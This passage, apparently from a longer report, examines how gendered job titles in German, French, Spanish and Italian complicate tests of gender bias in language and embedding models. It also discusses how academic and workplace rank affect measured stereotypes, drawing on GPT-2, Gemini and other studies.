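It may also be possible to change a model's wording without retraining it. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identified individual units in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. When the researchers switched off the units for the two unwanted categories, the models' rewrites contained fewer words of the wrong kind than with existing methods. Most of the units were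 in the first few layers, where they may only be recognising words such as "she" and "congresswoman". The intervention offers a way to control the form of a title, but the experiment did not test which jobs the models choose for women and men.

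## What happens in languages where most job titles carry a gender?

In German, French, Spanish and Italian, most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, so the problem English has with "waiter" and "waitress" affects most jobs. Researchers who count the two forms separately will mostly measure grammar. The forms also affect software that handles job titles. In one test, "Autor" and "Autorin" (a male and a female author) produced different lists of official job categories.

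### Grammatical gender and the generic masculine

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. German has three: "der Mond" (the moon) is masculine, "die Sonne" (the sun) is feminine and "das Boot" (the boat) is neuter. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* distinguishes this from lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning (as in "aunt" and "uncle"), and from referential gender, the gender of the actual person. "Autorin" (female author) is feminine in both grammar and meaning, while "der Mond" is masculine only in grammar.

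The number of job titles with separate masculine and feminine forms varies by language. García-Sardiña and colleagues translated 104 English job titles and got such pairs for 99 of them in German, 81 in Spanish, 75 in Portuguese and 60 in French. The rest have one form for everyone, such as the Portuguese "analista de dados" (data analyst). The counts are approximate because the translations came from Google Translate and the researchers corrected only the Spanish ones.

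In German, "Lehrerin" always means a female teacher, but "Lehrer" can mean a male teacher or any teacher, and its plural can cover a mixed group. Linguists call this wider use the generic masculine. English has a few similar cases, such as "congressman" for any member of Congress. Because of the generic masculine, counting the masculine titles in a German text does not show how many men it mentions.

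Readers tend to picture men when a job title is a masculine plural. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues in which people read about a group of workers and then judged whether a second sentence, which might refer to some of them as women, was a sensible continuation. English readers followed stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German readers, who saw masculine plural titles, leaned towards men even for jobs usually associated with women.

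In another French experiment, described in *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages*, participants judged whether a relative, such as "tante" (aunt), could belong to a group named by a job title. They said yes faster and more often for male relatives than for female ones, even when the group was "infirmiers" (nurses, in the masculine plural). The review *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* reports the same bias from several other methods, including having people write stories or estimate how many women attend a conference. A few experiments found no effect, as *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* notes. But for job titles and similar nouns, *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* describes the bias as consistent across German, French and Norwegian.

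Language models often use the generic masculine. Doyen and Todirascu gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, everyday questions in French that did not refer to any particular person. About 28% of the answers contained a generic masculine noun, but 79% did when the question itself contained one. Many answers to questions without one did not mention people at all. Among those that did, 69% to 76% used the generic masculine, and human-written answers had similar rates. The models therefore follow ordinary French usage, but their readers may still picture men.

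### Why an English test can fail

Counting the masculine and feminine forms of a job title as separate jobs distorts results far more in German than in English. If every German title had two forms and a model gave women and men exactly the same jobs, the distance D between their job lists would be 1, the highest possible value, instead of 0. In English, counting waitress and waiter separately added only 0.04 to D for GPT-2.

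Tests in which the researcher names the job can fail too, as an early study of BERT showed. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, built sentences such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" from 60 jobs and 18 words for people, in English and German. They hid the word for the person and measured how much the job title changed its probability:

association = ln[P(person word, job title visible) ÷ P(person word, job title hidden)]

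A positive score means the title makes the person word more likely. The table shows average scores for jobs that in the United States are held mostly by women, by both genders about equally, or mostly by men.

| Jobs | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
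| mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the gender balance of the workforce, but in German the type of job makes almost no difference. The German sentence calls the mother a "Feuerwehrfrau" (literally a fire-brigade woman), so the title reveals the gender of the hidden word. Feminine titles made female words roughly eight times as likely, and masculine titles made male words roughly four times as likely. The weaker effect of masculine titles makes sense if they can also refer to women.

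Despite these German scores, BERT may have had stereotypes about jobs that the test couldn't detect because the agreement between title and person was too strong. A better test might have the model choose between "Feuerwehrmann" and "Feuerwehrfrau" after an opening that doesn't reveal the person's gender. The generic masculine would lower the share of feminine forms for every job, so comparing jobs with each other would be more informative than the overall share.

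Newer models follow the grammar just as closely. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) had seven models, including Llama 3.3, fill in a pronoun in German sentences such as "The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends". When the job title was masculine or feminine, the models almost always chose the matching pronoun. They made many more mistakes when the text mentioned other people with different pronouns in between, but were about equally accurate for "er" (he) and "sie" (she).

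Some of the mistakes looked like stereotypes. In one grammatical case, the models used the masculine pronoun too often for hairdressers and chefs, and the feminine one too often for cashiers and counsellors. But a model's pattern in one case did not significantly predict its pattern in another, and the patterns mostly differed between models. Mewes and colleagues conclude that stereotyping is weak in this test and suggest that the extra gender marking in German reduces it. Their conclusion covers only pronouns that follow a gendered title, not whether a model would write "Tierarzt" or "Tierärztin" (a male or female vet) in the first place.

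### Job suggestions in Spanish and German

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues sorted the jobs that models suggested for an out-of-work friend into broad categories, which merged the gendered forms. Before sorting, the number of distinct titles differed greatly between languages. Llama 3 Instruct produced about 11,600 distinct titles from 281,000 suggestions in English, 38,100 from 216,000 in Spanish, and 34,400 from 129,000 in German. The researchers attribute the difference to gendered variants, but these probably explain only part of it, because giving every English title a second form would raise the English total to only about 23,300. More varied phrasing may account for some of the rest.

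After sorting, Spanish prompts produced more balanced results than English or German ones, even though Spanish marks gender more often than English does. The researchers tentatively suggest that pronouns in the prompt may influence the model less in Spanish because Spanish speakers often leave them out, but they did not test this.

Latxa, the version of Llama 2 with extra training in Basque, also linked women with jobs such as waitress and cleaner, even though Basque has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. When the prompt gave the United States as the friend's current country, Latxa's bias scores were up to four times those of the original Llama 2. All of Latxa's prompts were in English, though, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in Basque.

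### Autor and Autorin in an official classification

Gendered forms can also affect statistics about real workers. When people describe their job in a survey, someone has to assign each answer to an official category. *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) tested whether embedding models, which turn text into vectors, suggest the same categories for the masculine and feminine forms of a German job title.

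The titles came from a 2019 telephone survey of 1,415 adults in Germany, whose jobs professional coders had already classified. The researchers kept the titles that respondents had given in both forms, which left 39 pairs, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin". Five embedding models then compared each title with the 1,286 categories of the official German classification, using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

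Here a is the vector for the title and b is the vector for a category. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each title, the researchers took the five categories with the highest scores. They repeated the test with seven versions of the category text, using its description, typical tasks and example job titles alone and in every combination.

"Autor" and "Autorin" shared their first suggestion, but three of their five suggestions differed. The list for "Autor" included composer and publishing manager, while the list for "Autorin" included editor and notary. A notary's work has little to do with an author's, but "Notarin" ends much like "Autorin", which fits what the researchers suggest, that the models respond to a title's spelling as well as its meaning.

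Between 21 and 32 of the 39 pairs (54% to 82%) received different lists, depending on the model and the category text. The table also shows how often the list included the category that the professional coders had chosen.

| Embedding model | Pairs with different lists | Correct category in the list, average | Largest gap in accuracy between the forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56–77% | 62% | 18 points, favouring feminine titles |
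| IBM | 64–77% | 51% | 15 points, favouring masculine titles |
| Google | 59–82% | about 50% | under 10 points |
| Alibaba | 54–77% | about 50% | under 10 points |
| MiniLM | 54–72% | about 50% | under 10 points |

The differences between lists are good evidence that the models do not treat the two forms as the same title. They are weaker evidence of how much this matters, because two lists count as different even if only one of the five suggestions changes. The study also does not compare this effect with that of other small changes in wording. If two gender-neutral synonyms also produced different lists most of the time, the problem would be a general sensitivity to wording rather than to gender.

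The accuracy gaps are much less certain. OpenAI's 18-point gap comes from 28 correct feminine titles (72%) and 21 correct masculine ones (54%), out of 39 pairs. If only the feminine form succeeded in seven pairs and only the masculine form in none, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1.6% of the time. If the split were nine pairs to two, the figure would be about 6.5%. This was also the largest of 35 gaps (five models with seven category texts each), and the largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. OpenAI's model favoured feminine titles with five of the seven texts, but all seven tests used the same 39 pairs, so they are not independent.

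The correct answers for the masculine and feminine titles also came from different people. The first "Berater" and the first "Beraterin" (consultants) in the survey may have done different work and belonged in different categories, which could create a gap even if the model were unbiased. Kononykhina and colleagues say that gaps under 10 points, which amount to three titles at most, may be noise.

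### Matching job titles in four languages

Recruitment software does a similar task when it searches for vacancies that match a candidate's current title. García-Sardiña and colleagues built their test from an English collection of job titles with good matches already marked. To get masculine and feminine forms, they translated "He is: [job title]" and "She is: [job title]" into German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, then removed the added words. They removed duplicates (for example, "lawyer" and "attorney" both become "abogada" in the Spanish feminine) and labelled a title neutral if both translations were the same.

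Each of five embedding models then ranked the same long list of titles twice, once for the feminine query and once for the masculine one. The researchers compared the two rankings, S and T, using a version of rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 ÷ k) × Σ (number of titles in the top d of both S and T) ÷ d

The sum runs over every depth d from 1 to k, the length of the list. The table shows the calculation for the first four places for "abogada" and "abogado" (a female and a male lawyer), as ranked by the base version of the E5 model.

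| Depth | Next title for "abogada" | Next title for "abogado" | Titles in both lists so far | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abogado adjunto (associate lawyer) | abogado (lawyer) | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | abogado | abogado de tribunales (court lawyer) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | asociado (associate) | abogado adjunto | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | agente judicial (court officer) | abogado litigante (litigator) | 2 | 0.50 |

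The average of the four overlaps is 0.42. A score of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

The next table gives the average score for each list of masculine titles. A lower score means that the gender of the query made more difference.

| Model | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| E5 large | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.924 |
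| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.902 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, large | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| MiniLM | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

When the lists contained feminine titles instead, the scores of the two E5 models fell by 3 to 6 points, while the other models' scores changed by less than one point.

The original version of rank-biased overlap gives exponentially less weight to lower places, but the formula printed in the paper weights every depth equally. If the scores were calculated this way, the first 20 depths in a list of more than 2,000 titles would contribute less than 1% of the score. Two long lists in unrelated order would score about 0.5 rather than 0, and a list compared with its own reverse would score about 0.31, not 0.5 as the paper states. A score of 0.91 therefore shows that gender changed the ranking somewhere, but not that it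 changed the results a recruiter would look at.

The lawyer example shows that the top of the list can change a lot. Only 10 of the first 20 titles appear in both lists. Words for associates, assistants or interns appear in eight of the top 20 titles for "abogada" but only two for "abogado". This is an extreme case, because García-Sardiña and colleagues chose the pair for having the lowest Spanish score for that model. Still, it is a reason to investigate whether feminine titles lead to junior jobs, which studies of workplace rank in Italian and Hindi test more directly.

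The researchers also measured accuracy. In French, all five models ranked relevant jobs higher for masculine queries, whichever form the list used. In Spanish, masculine queries did better on masculine lists for all five models, and feminine queries did better on feminine lists for four of them. The gaps were small, about 0.02 to 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale for the Spanish masculine lists. But if employers advertise jobs in the masculine, a woman who enters her title in the feminine will get slightly worse matches. MiniLM was the least sensitive to gender in three of the four languages but also the least accurate model overall, so a high overlap score alone does not show that a system matches jobs well.

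### When there is no accepted neutral form

In English, a writer can usually avoid a gendered job title by replacing a word like "waitress" with "server". Italian has no equally accepted solution. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto et al., 2025) lists several partial ones. Some nouns have one form for both genders, but the words around them may still reveal the gender. For example, "l'agente" (the agent) can be a man or a woman, but the plural is "le agenti" for women and "gli agenti" for men. Writers can also use a phrase with "persona" (person), or replace the ending with an asterisk, as in "avvocat*" for a lawyer. The asterisk is common online but not widely accepted elsewhere.

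German has a few neutral nouns, such as "Lehrkraft" (literally "teaching force") for a teacher. Writers can also combine the masculine and feminine forms with a star, as in "Lehrer*in". French writers sometimes give both forms in full or add the feminine ending in brackets, as in "vendeur(euse)" for a salesperson. These spellings explicitly include women, and the star can also be meant to include non-binary people. Naming both genders seems to bring women to mind more often. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2017 French survey in which people asked to name a celebrity chose women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording.

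Models rarely write inclusive forms unprompted. In Doyen and Todirascu's French experiment, these forms made up less than 1% of the nouns for people in every model's answers. Neutral nouns, mainly "personne", made up 15% to 18% when the question contained no generic masculine. The same paper mentions a 2026 German study by Schmidt and Hess in which a strict instruction to use gender-neutral language substantially increased neutral and mixed forms.

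Models also have trouble understanding the forms. Casula and colleagues had nine open models complete sentences about workers in English and Italian, and two annotators checked 4,500 of the results by hand. The Italian prompts used masculine, feminine or neutral titles, while the English ones used "he", "she" or "they". The models never changed the gender of a man in either language. In Italian, they changed it in 9% of completions about women and 25% of those with a neutral title, nearly always to masculine. The English figures were close to 0% and 2%. (The paper's text gives an overall Italian rate of 36.6%, but its table implies about 11%.)

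In Italian, instruction-trained models changed the gender in 12% of completions about women and 35% of neutral ones, compared with 5% and 16% for base models. Some of these changes may be ordinary usage rather than mistakes about the person. The annotators counted "aspires to be a foreman" as an error when it described a woman, but Italian writers also use masculine titles for women, partly because some feminine titles are uncommon.

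Feminine titles also caused a problem with no real English equivalent. When completing sentences, the models treated about 28% of feminine Italian titles as referring to an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole rather than an individual person, compared with 8% of masculine ones. One reason is that Italian uses some of the same endings for female workers and machines. For example, "attrice" means "actress" and "lavatrice" means "washing machine". A study that counts only completions about people would therefore exclude a larger share of the feminine titles than of the masculine ones.

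Lists of typical words need the same care as lists of jobs. Casula and colleagues extracted the words that most distinguished completions about women from those about men. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the women's list includes "professoressa" and the men's list "professore", the feminine and masculine forms of "professor". They also mention "scienziata" (a female scientist) as a prestigious word that models link with women, but the feminine ending alone would make it more common in sentences about women. Merging the two forms of each word before extracting the lists would show whether models give scientific jobs to women more often than to men.

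Inclusive spellings need their own rule. "Lehrer*in" is a neutral form and should be grouped with "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" as one job. If a model writes "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" for teachers in general, a program that looks for separate words will count one female title and one male title. The phrase should count as a single mention of the job with no gender assigned, because it names one job and doesn't indicate how many of the teachers are women. Kononykhina and colleagues recommend that surveys accept answers such as "Lehrkraft" and "Lehrer*in", but they did not test whether embedding models classify these more consistently.

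## Is an assistant professor counted as a professor?

An assistant professor counts as a professor when the question is what job someone has, but not when it is how senior they are. The choice affects the measured share of women. In one test of GPT-2, women made up 16% of the people it described after the word "professor" and 42% after "assistant professor". Merging the two titles gives a figure between these, which depends on how often the model uses each title.

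Waitress and waiter name the same work, so merging them only removes a difference in wording. But titles of different rank differ in pay, authority and usually experience. If a model describes men as professors and women as assistant professors, it is stereotyping women's work, even though everyone has a university job.

Job titles that share a word don't always belong in the same category. An assistant coach is a coach, but a vice president is not a president, and an assistant to the manager is not a manager. A program that searches for "professor" will also match "assistant professor", so it may merge the two ranks by accident. Searching for the longest titles first avoids this.

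Kirk and colleagues kept assistant professor and professor separate in their GPT-2 study, but did not report what difference this made. The difference was probably tiny, because both titles were too rare to be included in the study's list of common jobs, and together they made up at most 0.5% of the completions of the base prompts.

### What "professor" means

The three main faculty ranks at most US universities are assistant, associate and full professor. People often shorten "full professor" to "professor", but they also use the word for all three ranks, or for almost anyone who teaches at a university.

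The share of women in the labour baseline depends on who counts as a professor. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys computing departments every year, mostly in the United States. In CRA's *2019 Taulbee Survey* (2020), women were 15.7% of full professors, 19.7% of full, associate and assistant professors combined, and 22.6% of all faculty, which includes instructors and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate). A model that made 16% of its professors women could be almost exactly right or nearly 7 points too low.

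### An experiment with junior and senior titles

*Towards Understanding Gender-Seniority Compound Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2022) provides the most direct evidence on academic rank. Honnavalli, Parekh and colleagues tested GPT-2 on US senators and computer science professors because both jobs have clear levels of seniority. Each state has two senators, and the one who has served longer is the senior senator. They treated assistant professors as junior and associate professors as senior.

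They left out full professors because their method relied on Google searches for a person's name and rank, and a search for "professor" would also have returned assistant and associate professors.

In one of the paper's two experiments, the researchers wrote ten openings that did not indicate gender, such as "The senator is". They then made versions with "junior senator" and "senior senator", and did the same with the professors' titles. GPT-2 completed each opening 50 times, giving 500 texts per title. Paid online workers marked whether each text described the person in female language, male language, both or neither. The published percentages for women and men add up to 100, so they appear to leave out the texts marked "both" or "neither".

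| Title in the prompt | Women in GPT-2's texts | Real share used in the paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor | 15.8% | 22.6% | −6.8 points |
| assistant professor | 42.4% | 23.9% | +18.5 points |
| associate professor | 34.1% | 22.6% | +11.5 points |
| senator | 16.5% | 26.0% | −9.5 points |
| junior senator | 23.5% | 30.0% | −6.5 points (not significant) |
| senior senator | 15.1% | 22.0% | −6.9 points (not significant) |

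Honnavalli and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 links women with junior positions and men with senior ones, and does so more strongly than the real figures justify.

The senator results only partly support this. The share of women in GPT-2's output was 8.4 points higher among junior senators than among senior ones, close to the real gap of 8 points, but GPT-2 wrote about too few women senators overall.

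The gap between assistant and associate professors was 8.3 points, compared with 1.3 points in the real figures. The paper reports no significance test for this apparent exaggeration. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all 500 texts for each title contained gendered language (p of about 0.007), but the evidence would be weaker if only 200 did (p of about 0.09). The texts also came from ten openings per title, so they are not fully independent.

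The 22.6% baseline for "professor" matches CRA's figure for all faculty, which includes even postdocs. If "professor" in GPT-2's output means only the top rank, the right baseline is 15.7%, which GPT-2's 15.8% almost matches.

The other problem is that the real shares are for computer science, but the prompts may not have specified that field. The paper's example prompts, all about senators, are as short as "The senator is". If the professor prompts were equally short, nothing in them pointed to computer science. Across science and engineering, women held 44.7% of assistant, 39.1% of associate and 28.2% of full professorships in 2019, by the counts in *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. These counts cover people with doctorates in those fields who work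 at four-year institutions. GPT-2's figures are below all three. Whether it wrote about too many female assistant professors or slightly too few therefore depends on the field used for comparison.

### Merging the ranks

Suppose a model uses the plain title "professor" in 60% of its texts about professors, "assistant professor" in 30% and "associate professor" in 10%. With GPT-2's gender shares, the merged job would be

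0.60 × 15.8% + 0.30 × 42.4% + 0.10 × 34.1% = 25.6% women.

The model's combined figure of 25.6% is only 3 points above the paper's real figure of 22.6% because the model gives one title too few women and the other two too many, and these errors offset each other. The combined figure is not close to the model's figure for any of the three titles.

The merged figure also changes with the mix of titles, even if the gender share of each title stays the same. The mixes below are invented.

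| Professor | Assistant professor | Associate professor | Merged share, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 18.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 25.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 35.4% |

Merging the titles can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose women's share in a newer model is 5 percentage points higher than in GPT-2 under every title, but the newer model uses the plain title 90% of the time and each ranked title 5% of the time. Women's merged share is then 23.0%, lower than the 25.6% in the first example. A researcher who saw only the merged figures would report that women's share had fallen.

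Counting the titles separately avoids this error but makes it harder to see how many women are professors of any kind. As with waitress and waiter, the solution is to report both the merged figure and the share of each gender holding each title.

With the 60/30/10 mix, half of the women in the merged job are assistant professors, compared with 23% of the men, and 37% of the women have the plain title, compared with 68% of the men. In CRA's 2019 survey, 33% of the women and 26% of the men in the three ranks were assistant professors, so some difference is realistic, but not one this large. The exact percentages for the merged job depend on the invented mix. A study of real completions could count the ranks within each gender.

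Reporting this split matters more for ranks than for waitress and waiter, because it may contain most of the stereotype.

### Swapping ranks in real sentences

Honnavalli and colleagues' other experiment measured how well GPT-2 predicted existing sentences about real people. They searched Google for the names and ranks of 2,220 computer science professors and the 100 senators of 2020, then collected the short extracts shown under the results. Paid online workers checked that each extract contained the right name and rank, which left 1,564 extracts about senators and 4,179 about professors.

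The researchers made two altered copies of each extract. In one, they swapped the rank, so that "assistant professor" became "associate professor" or the reverse. In the other, they changed the pronouns and replaced the person's name with the name of someone of the same rank but the other gender.

They then calculated each text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts it:

perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln P(word | earlier words)]

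Here N is the number of words or word pieces in the text. If a model gave every word a probability of 1 in 60, the perplexity would be 60. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The table shows the average perplexity before and after swapping the rank, with equal numbers of extracts for women and men.

| Person in the original text | Original | Rank swapped | Change |
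|---|---|---|---|
| female assistant professor | 79.25 | 78.08 | −1.17 (not significant) |
| male assistant professor | 73.52 | 72.76 | −0.76 (not significant) |
| female associate professor | 78.05 | 80.03 | +1.98 |
| male associate professor | 78.87 | 80.48 | +1.61 |
| female junior senator | 60.99 | 61.38 | +0.39 (not significant) |
| male junior senator | 63.79 | 63.09 | −0.70 |
| female senior senator | 48.04 | 48.79 | +0.75 |
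| male senior senator | 54.72 | 56.41 | +1.69 |

If GPT-2 links women with junior rank, demoting a woman should raise its perplexity less than demoting a man. This held for senators, where demotion raised perplexity by 0.75 for women and 1.69 for men. For professors, the increase was slightly larger for women (1.98) than for men (1.61). Promoting assistant professors also lowered perplexity a little more for women than for men, though neither drop was significant. The paper does not test whether any of these differences between women and men are larger than chance would produce.

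Swapping the person's gender gave clearer results, but they were similar at both ranks. Replacing a male professor with a woman raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6.57 for assistant professors and 6.88 for associate professors. Replacing a woman with a man made no significant difference at either rank (+0.40 and +1.47). GPT-2 therefore seems to assign a higher probability to text about male professors generally.

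Honnavalli and colleagues take the slightly larger rise in perplexity for associate professors as a sign of greater bias at the higher rank. But a random new name of either gender can make a sentence less predictable. For senators, whose names GPT-2 may have learned in training, every gender swap raised perplexity, by between 7.76 and 14.25. If changing the name adds the same amount in both directions, half the difference between the two swaps is the extra perplexity from a woman's name. That is about 3.1 for assistant professors and 2.7 for associate professors, so the bias is no greater at the higher rank.

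### Junior rank or the word "assistant"?

Women's high share among GPT-2's assistant professors could come from the word "assistant" rather than the rank. "Assistant" is also a job that people and models often link with women. Kirk and colleagues matched the job title "assistant" to the official category of secretaries and administrative assistants. When *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemini on sentences about a manager and an assistant, the model always took "she" to be the assistant. The word may therefore make GPT-2 more likely to write "she" even when the next word is "professor".

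This cannot fully explain the gap, because "associate professor" does not contain "assistant" and still had more than twice the female share of "professor". Perhaps adding any word to "professor" raises the share. Writers may use a full title mostly for real, present-day academics, in staff profiles or news reports, while "the professor" also appears in novels and older texts, where he is usually a man. A third possibility is that GPT-2 treats "professor" as the top rank. Its female shares of 42.4% for assistant professors, 34.1% for associate professors and 15.8% for professors would then fall with each promotion, as the real ones do, but much more steeply than in computer science. That would be the best evidence for Honnavalli and colleagues' conclusion, although it relies on a meaning of "professor" that they did not test.

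Other titles could help separate these explanations. For each explanation, the table shows how each title's share of women should compare with its base occupation's if that explanation alone were true.

| Title | Junior rank matters | The word "assistant" matters | Any added word matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| assistant professor | higher | higher | higher |
| associate professor | higher | same | higher |
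| visiting professor | about the same | same | higher |
| distinguished professor | lower | same | higher |
| assistant coach | higher | higher | higher |
| junior coach | higher | same | higher |

"Visiting professor" is a useful control because a visitor can hold any rank. Testing "assistant coach" would show whether the effect extends beyond universities, and comparing it with "junior coach" would separate the effect of the word "assistant" from the effect of rank. The comparisons would work best with several jobs, since "junior coach" might also suggest someone who coaches children.

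The senator results already provide one such control. The share of women was 7 points higher for "junior senator" than for "senator", but 1.4 points lower for "senior senator". If adding any word raised the share, it should have been higher for "senior senator" too. This suggests that rank has an effect, at least for senators. For professors, the experiment can't distinguish a stereotype about junior rank from the effects of the words themselves.

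### Women's share of each rank today

Any repeat of the experiment would need newer baselines. Women's share of computing professors was higher at every rank in 2025 than in 2019, according to CRA's *Faculty Demographics*. The *Data Snapshot* from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) covers all fields except medicine in autumn 2023.

| Faculty | Assistant | Associate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
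| Computing, 2019 (CRA) | 23.9% | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| Computing, 2025 (CRA) | 28.3% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Doctoral scientists and engineers, 2019 (NCSES) | 44.7% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| All nonmedical fields, 2023 (AAUP) | 54.5% | not given | 37.2% |

Women's share falls with rank in every row, so a model that matched the workforce would also have a higher share of women among its assistant professors than among its full professors. It would show a stereotype about rank only if its gap between the two ranks were larger than the real one. For a prompt that names no field, the gap across all fields (about 17 percentage points) is a better standard than the gap in computing (8 points).

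The 2019 and 2025 computing figures are not perfectly comparable, because different departments took part and, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, earlier surveys did not formally define the ranks. But CRA followed 89 departments and similar units that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Among these, women's share rose from 24.8% to 28.4% of assistant professors and from 16.1% to 20.1% of full professors, so most of the increase is probably real.

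Which ranks count as "professor" still matters as much as it did in 2019. In computing in 2025, women were 20.3% of full professors, 23.7% of assistant, associate and full professors combined, and 26.4% of all faculty. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by prompting a model with "full professor" as well as "professor", and by naming the field.

Nobody appears to have repeated Honnavalli and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on academic careers. It had an OpenAI model write CVs for invented researchers. The CVs differed systematically by gender, but the largest reported differences, including in who had tenure (a permanent post), were between prestigious and less prestigious universities. Howell and colleagues gave the model names and universities instead of ranks, so their results don't show whether "assistant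 professor" still leads a model to write about a woman. Other studies of newer models test workplace hierarchy with different jobs, such as managers and their assistants.

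## Do newer models place women lower in a workplace hierarchy?

Newer models often place women lower when an ambiguous sentence makes them choose between a senior and a junior worker. Results from stories are mixed, and in a 2026 hiring test women scored slightly higher than men for both senior and junior roles. Most of the strongest results compare two different jobs, such as manager and assistant, so they may come from stereotypes about those jobs rather than from rank.

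Researchers use "hierarchy" to mean three things. The first is rank within a job, as between a chef and a sous chef, who do similar work at different levels. The second is authority between different jobs, as when a manager can give an assistant orders. The third is a job's status or pay, as when a surgeon has higher status than a bank clerk without being the clerk's boss.

A model can have a gender stereotype about jobs without having one about rank. Suppose it makes every secretary a woman and every director a man, whether the post is junior or senior. Any sentence about a secretary and a director will then put the woman below the man, even though the model has no stereotype about rank. A test of rank has to keep the job the same and change only the level.

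### Managers, principals and chefs in Italian

*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on ambiguous Italian sentences. In one prompt, translated here, a manager and an assistant talked on the phone because she was late for the morning shift, and the model had to answer who was late. The researchers combined five such scenarios with three pairs of jobs, both pronouns and both orders of the two jobs to make 60 prompts. They chose Italian job titles that have the same form for men and women, so that only the pronoun would indicate gender. Each model answered each prompt 30 times, for 3,600 answers in total.

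The table shows how often each model gave the senior role to "he" and to "she". The odds ratio is the odds of the senior role for "he" divided by the odds for "she", so a ratio of 1 would mean the pronoun made no difference.

| Senior and junior role | Model | "He" is the senior | "She" is the senior | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| manager, assistant | GPT-4o mini | 94% | 3% | about 520 |
| manager, assistant | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 0% | no finite value |
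| principal, schoolteacher | GPT-4o mini | 32% | 7% | 6 |
| principal, schoolteacher | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 0% | no finite value |
| chef, sous chef | GPT-4o mini | 62% | 11% | 13 |
| chef, sous chef | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 7% | 16 |

The paper's English text uses "principal" and "professor" for the second pair, but the Italian word translated as "professor" is "insegnante", which means schoolteacher, so the result does not apply to university ranks.

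GPT-4o mini took "she" to be the assistant in 97% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 100%. These figures mean little without the ones for "he", because a model can favor the same job for both pronouns. GPT-4o mini, for example, chose the schoolteacher 93% of the time for "she" and 68% of the time for "he".

The scenarios may explain why. In each, someone is late for a shift, has a proposal to present, has had serious difficulties, reports an urgent task or is about to receive an award. Lateness and difficulties seem to suit a subordinate better than a boss. Across both pronouns, the models named the junior worker more often in every pair, from 52% of answers for GPT-4o mini with managers and assistants to 82% for Gemini with principals and teachers.

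This tilt cannot by itself create the gap between "he" and "she", because every scenario appeared with both pronouns, but it makes the figures for "she" look more extreme when read alone. The published tables pool the five scenarios, so they don't show whether "she" becomes the chef more often when the news is an award. If the gap came mainly from the scenarios about lateness and difficulties, the models might tend to attribute a man's failures to the boss and a woman's to the subordinate, which is a narrower pattern than reserving the senior role for men.

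Of the three pairs, only chef and sous chef are two ranks of the same job. Models link "assistant" with women whatever the other person does, and schoolteaching is also associated with women. Apart from its rank, "sous chef" has no such association, or a much weaker one. The odds ratios for this pair are still large, at 13 and 16, and are therefore the study's best evidence that these two models put women at a lower rank.

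The evidence is also narrow for 3,600 answers, because the models answered the same five sentences for each pair repeatedly. Every prompt asked for a short answer and presupposed that the question had one, and the researchers discarded fewer than 2% of the replies as too vague. Under these conditions, a model with only a mild preference for the sous chef may give that answer nearly every time.

### Hindi sentences in which both jobs lean male

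Another way to separate authority from job stereotypes is to pair two jobs that people associate with men. If a model still gives the woman the junior job, the link between women and secretarial work cannot be the reason. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Since Lawyers are Males*, tested such pairs in Hindi with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

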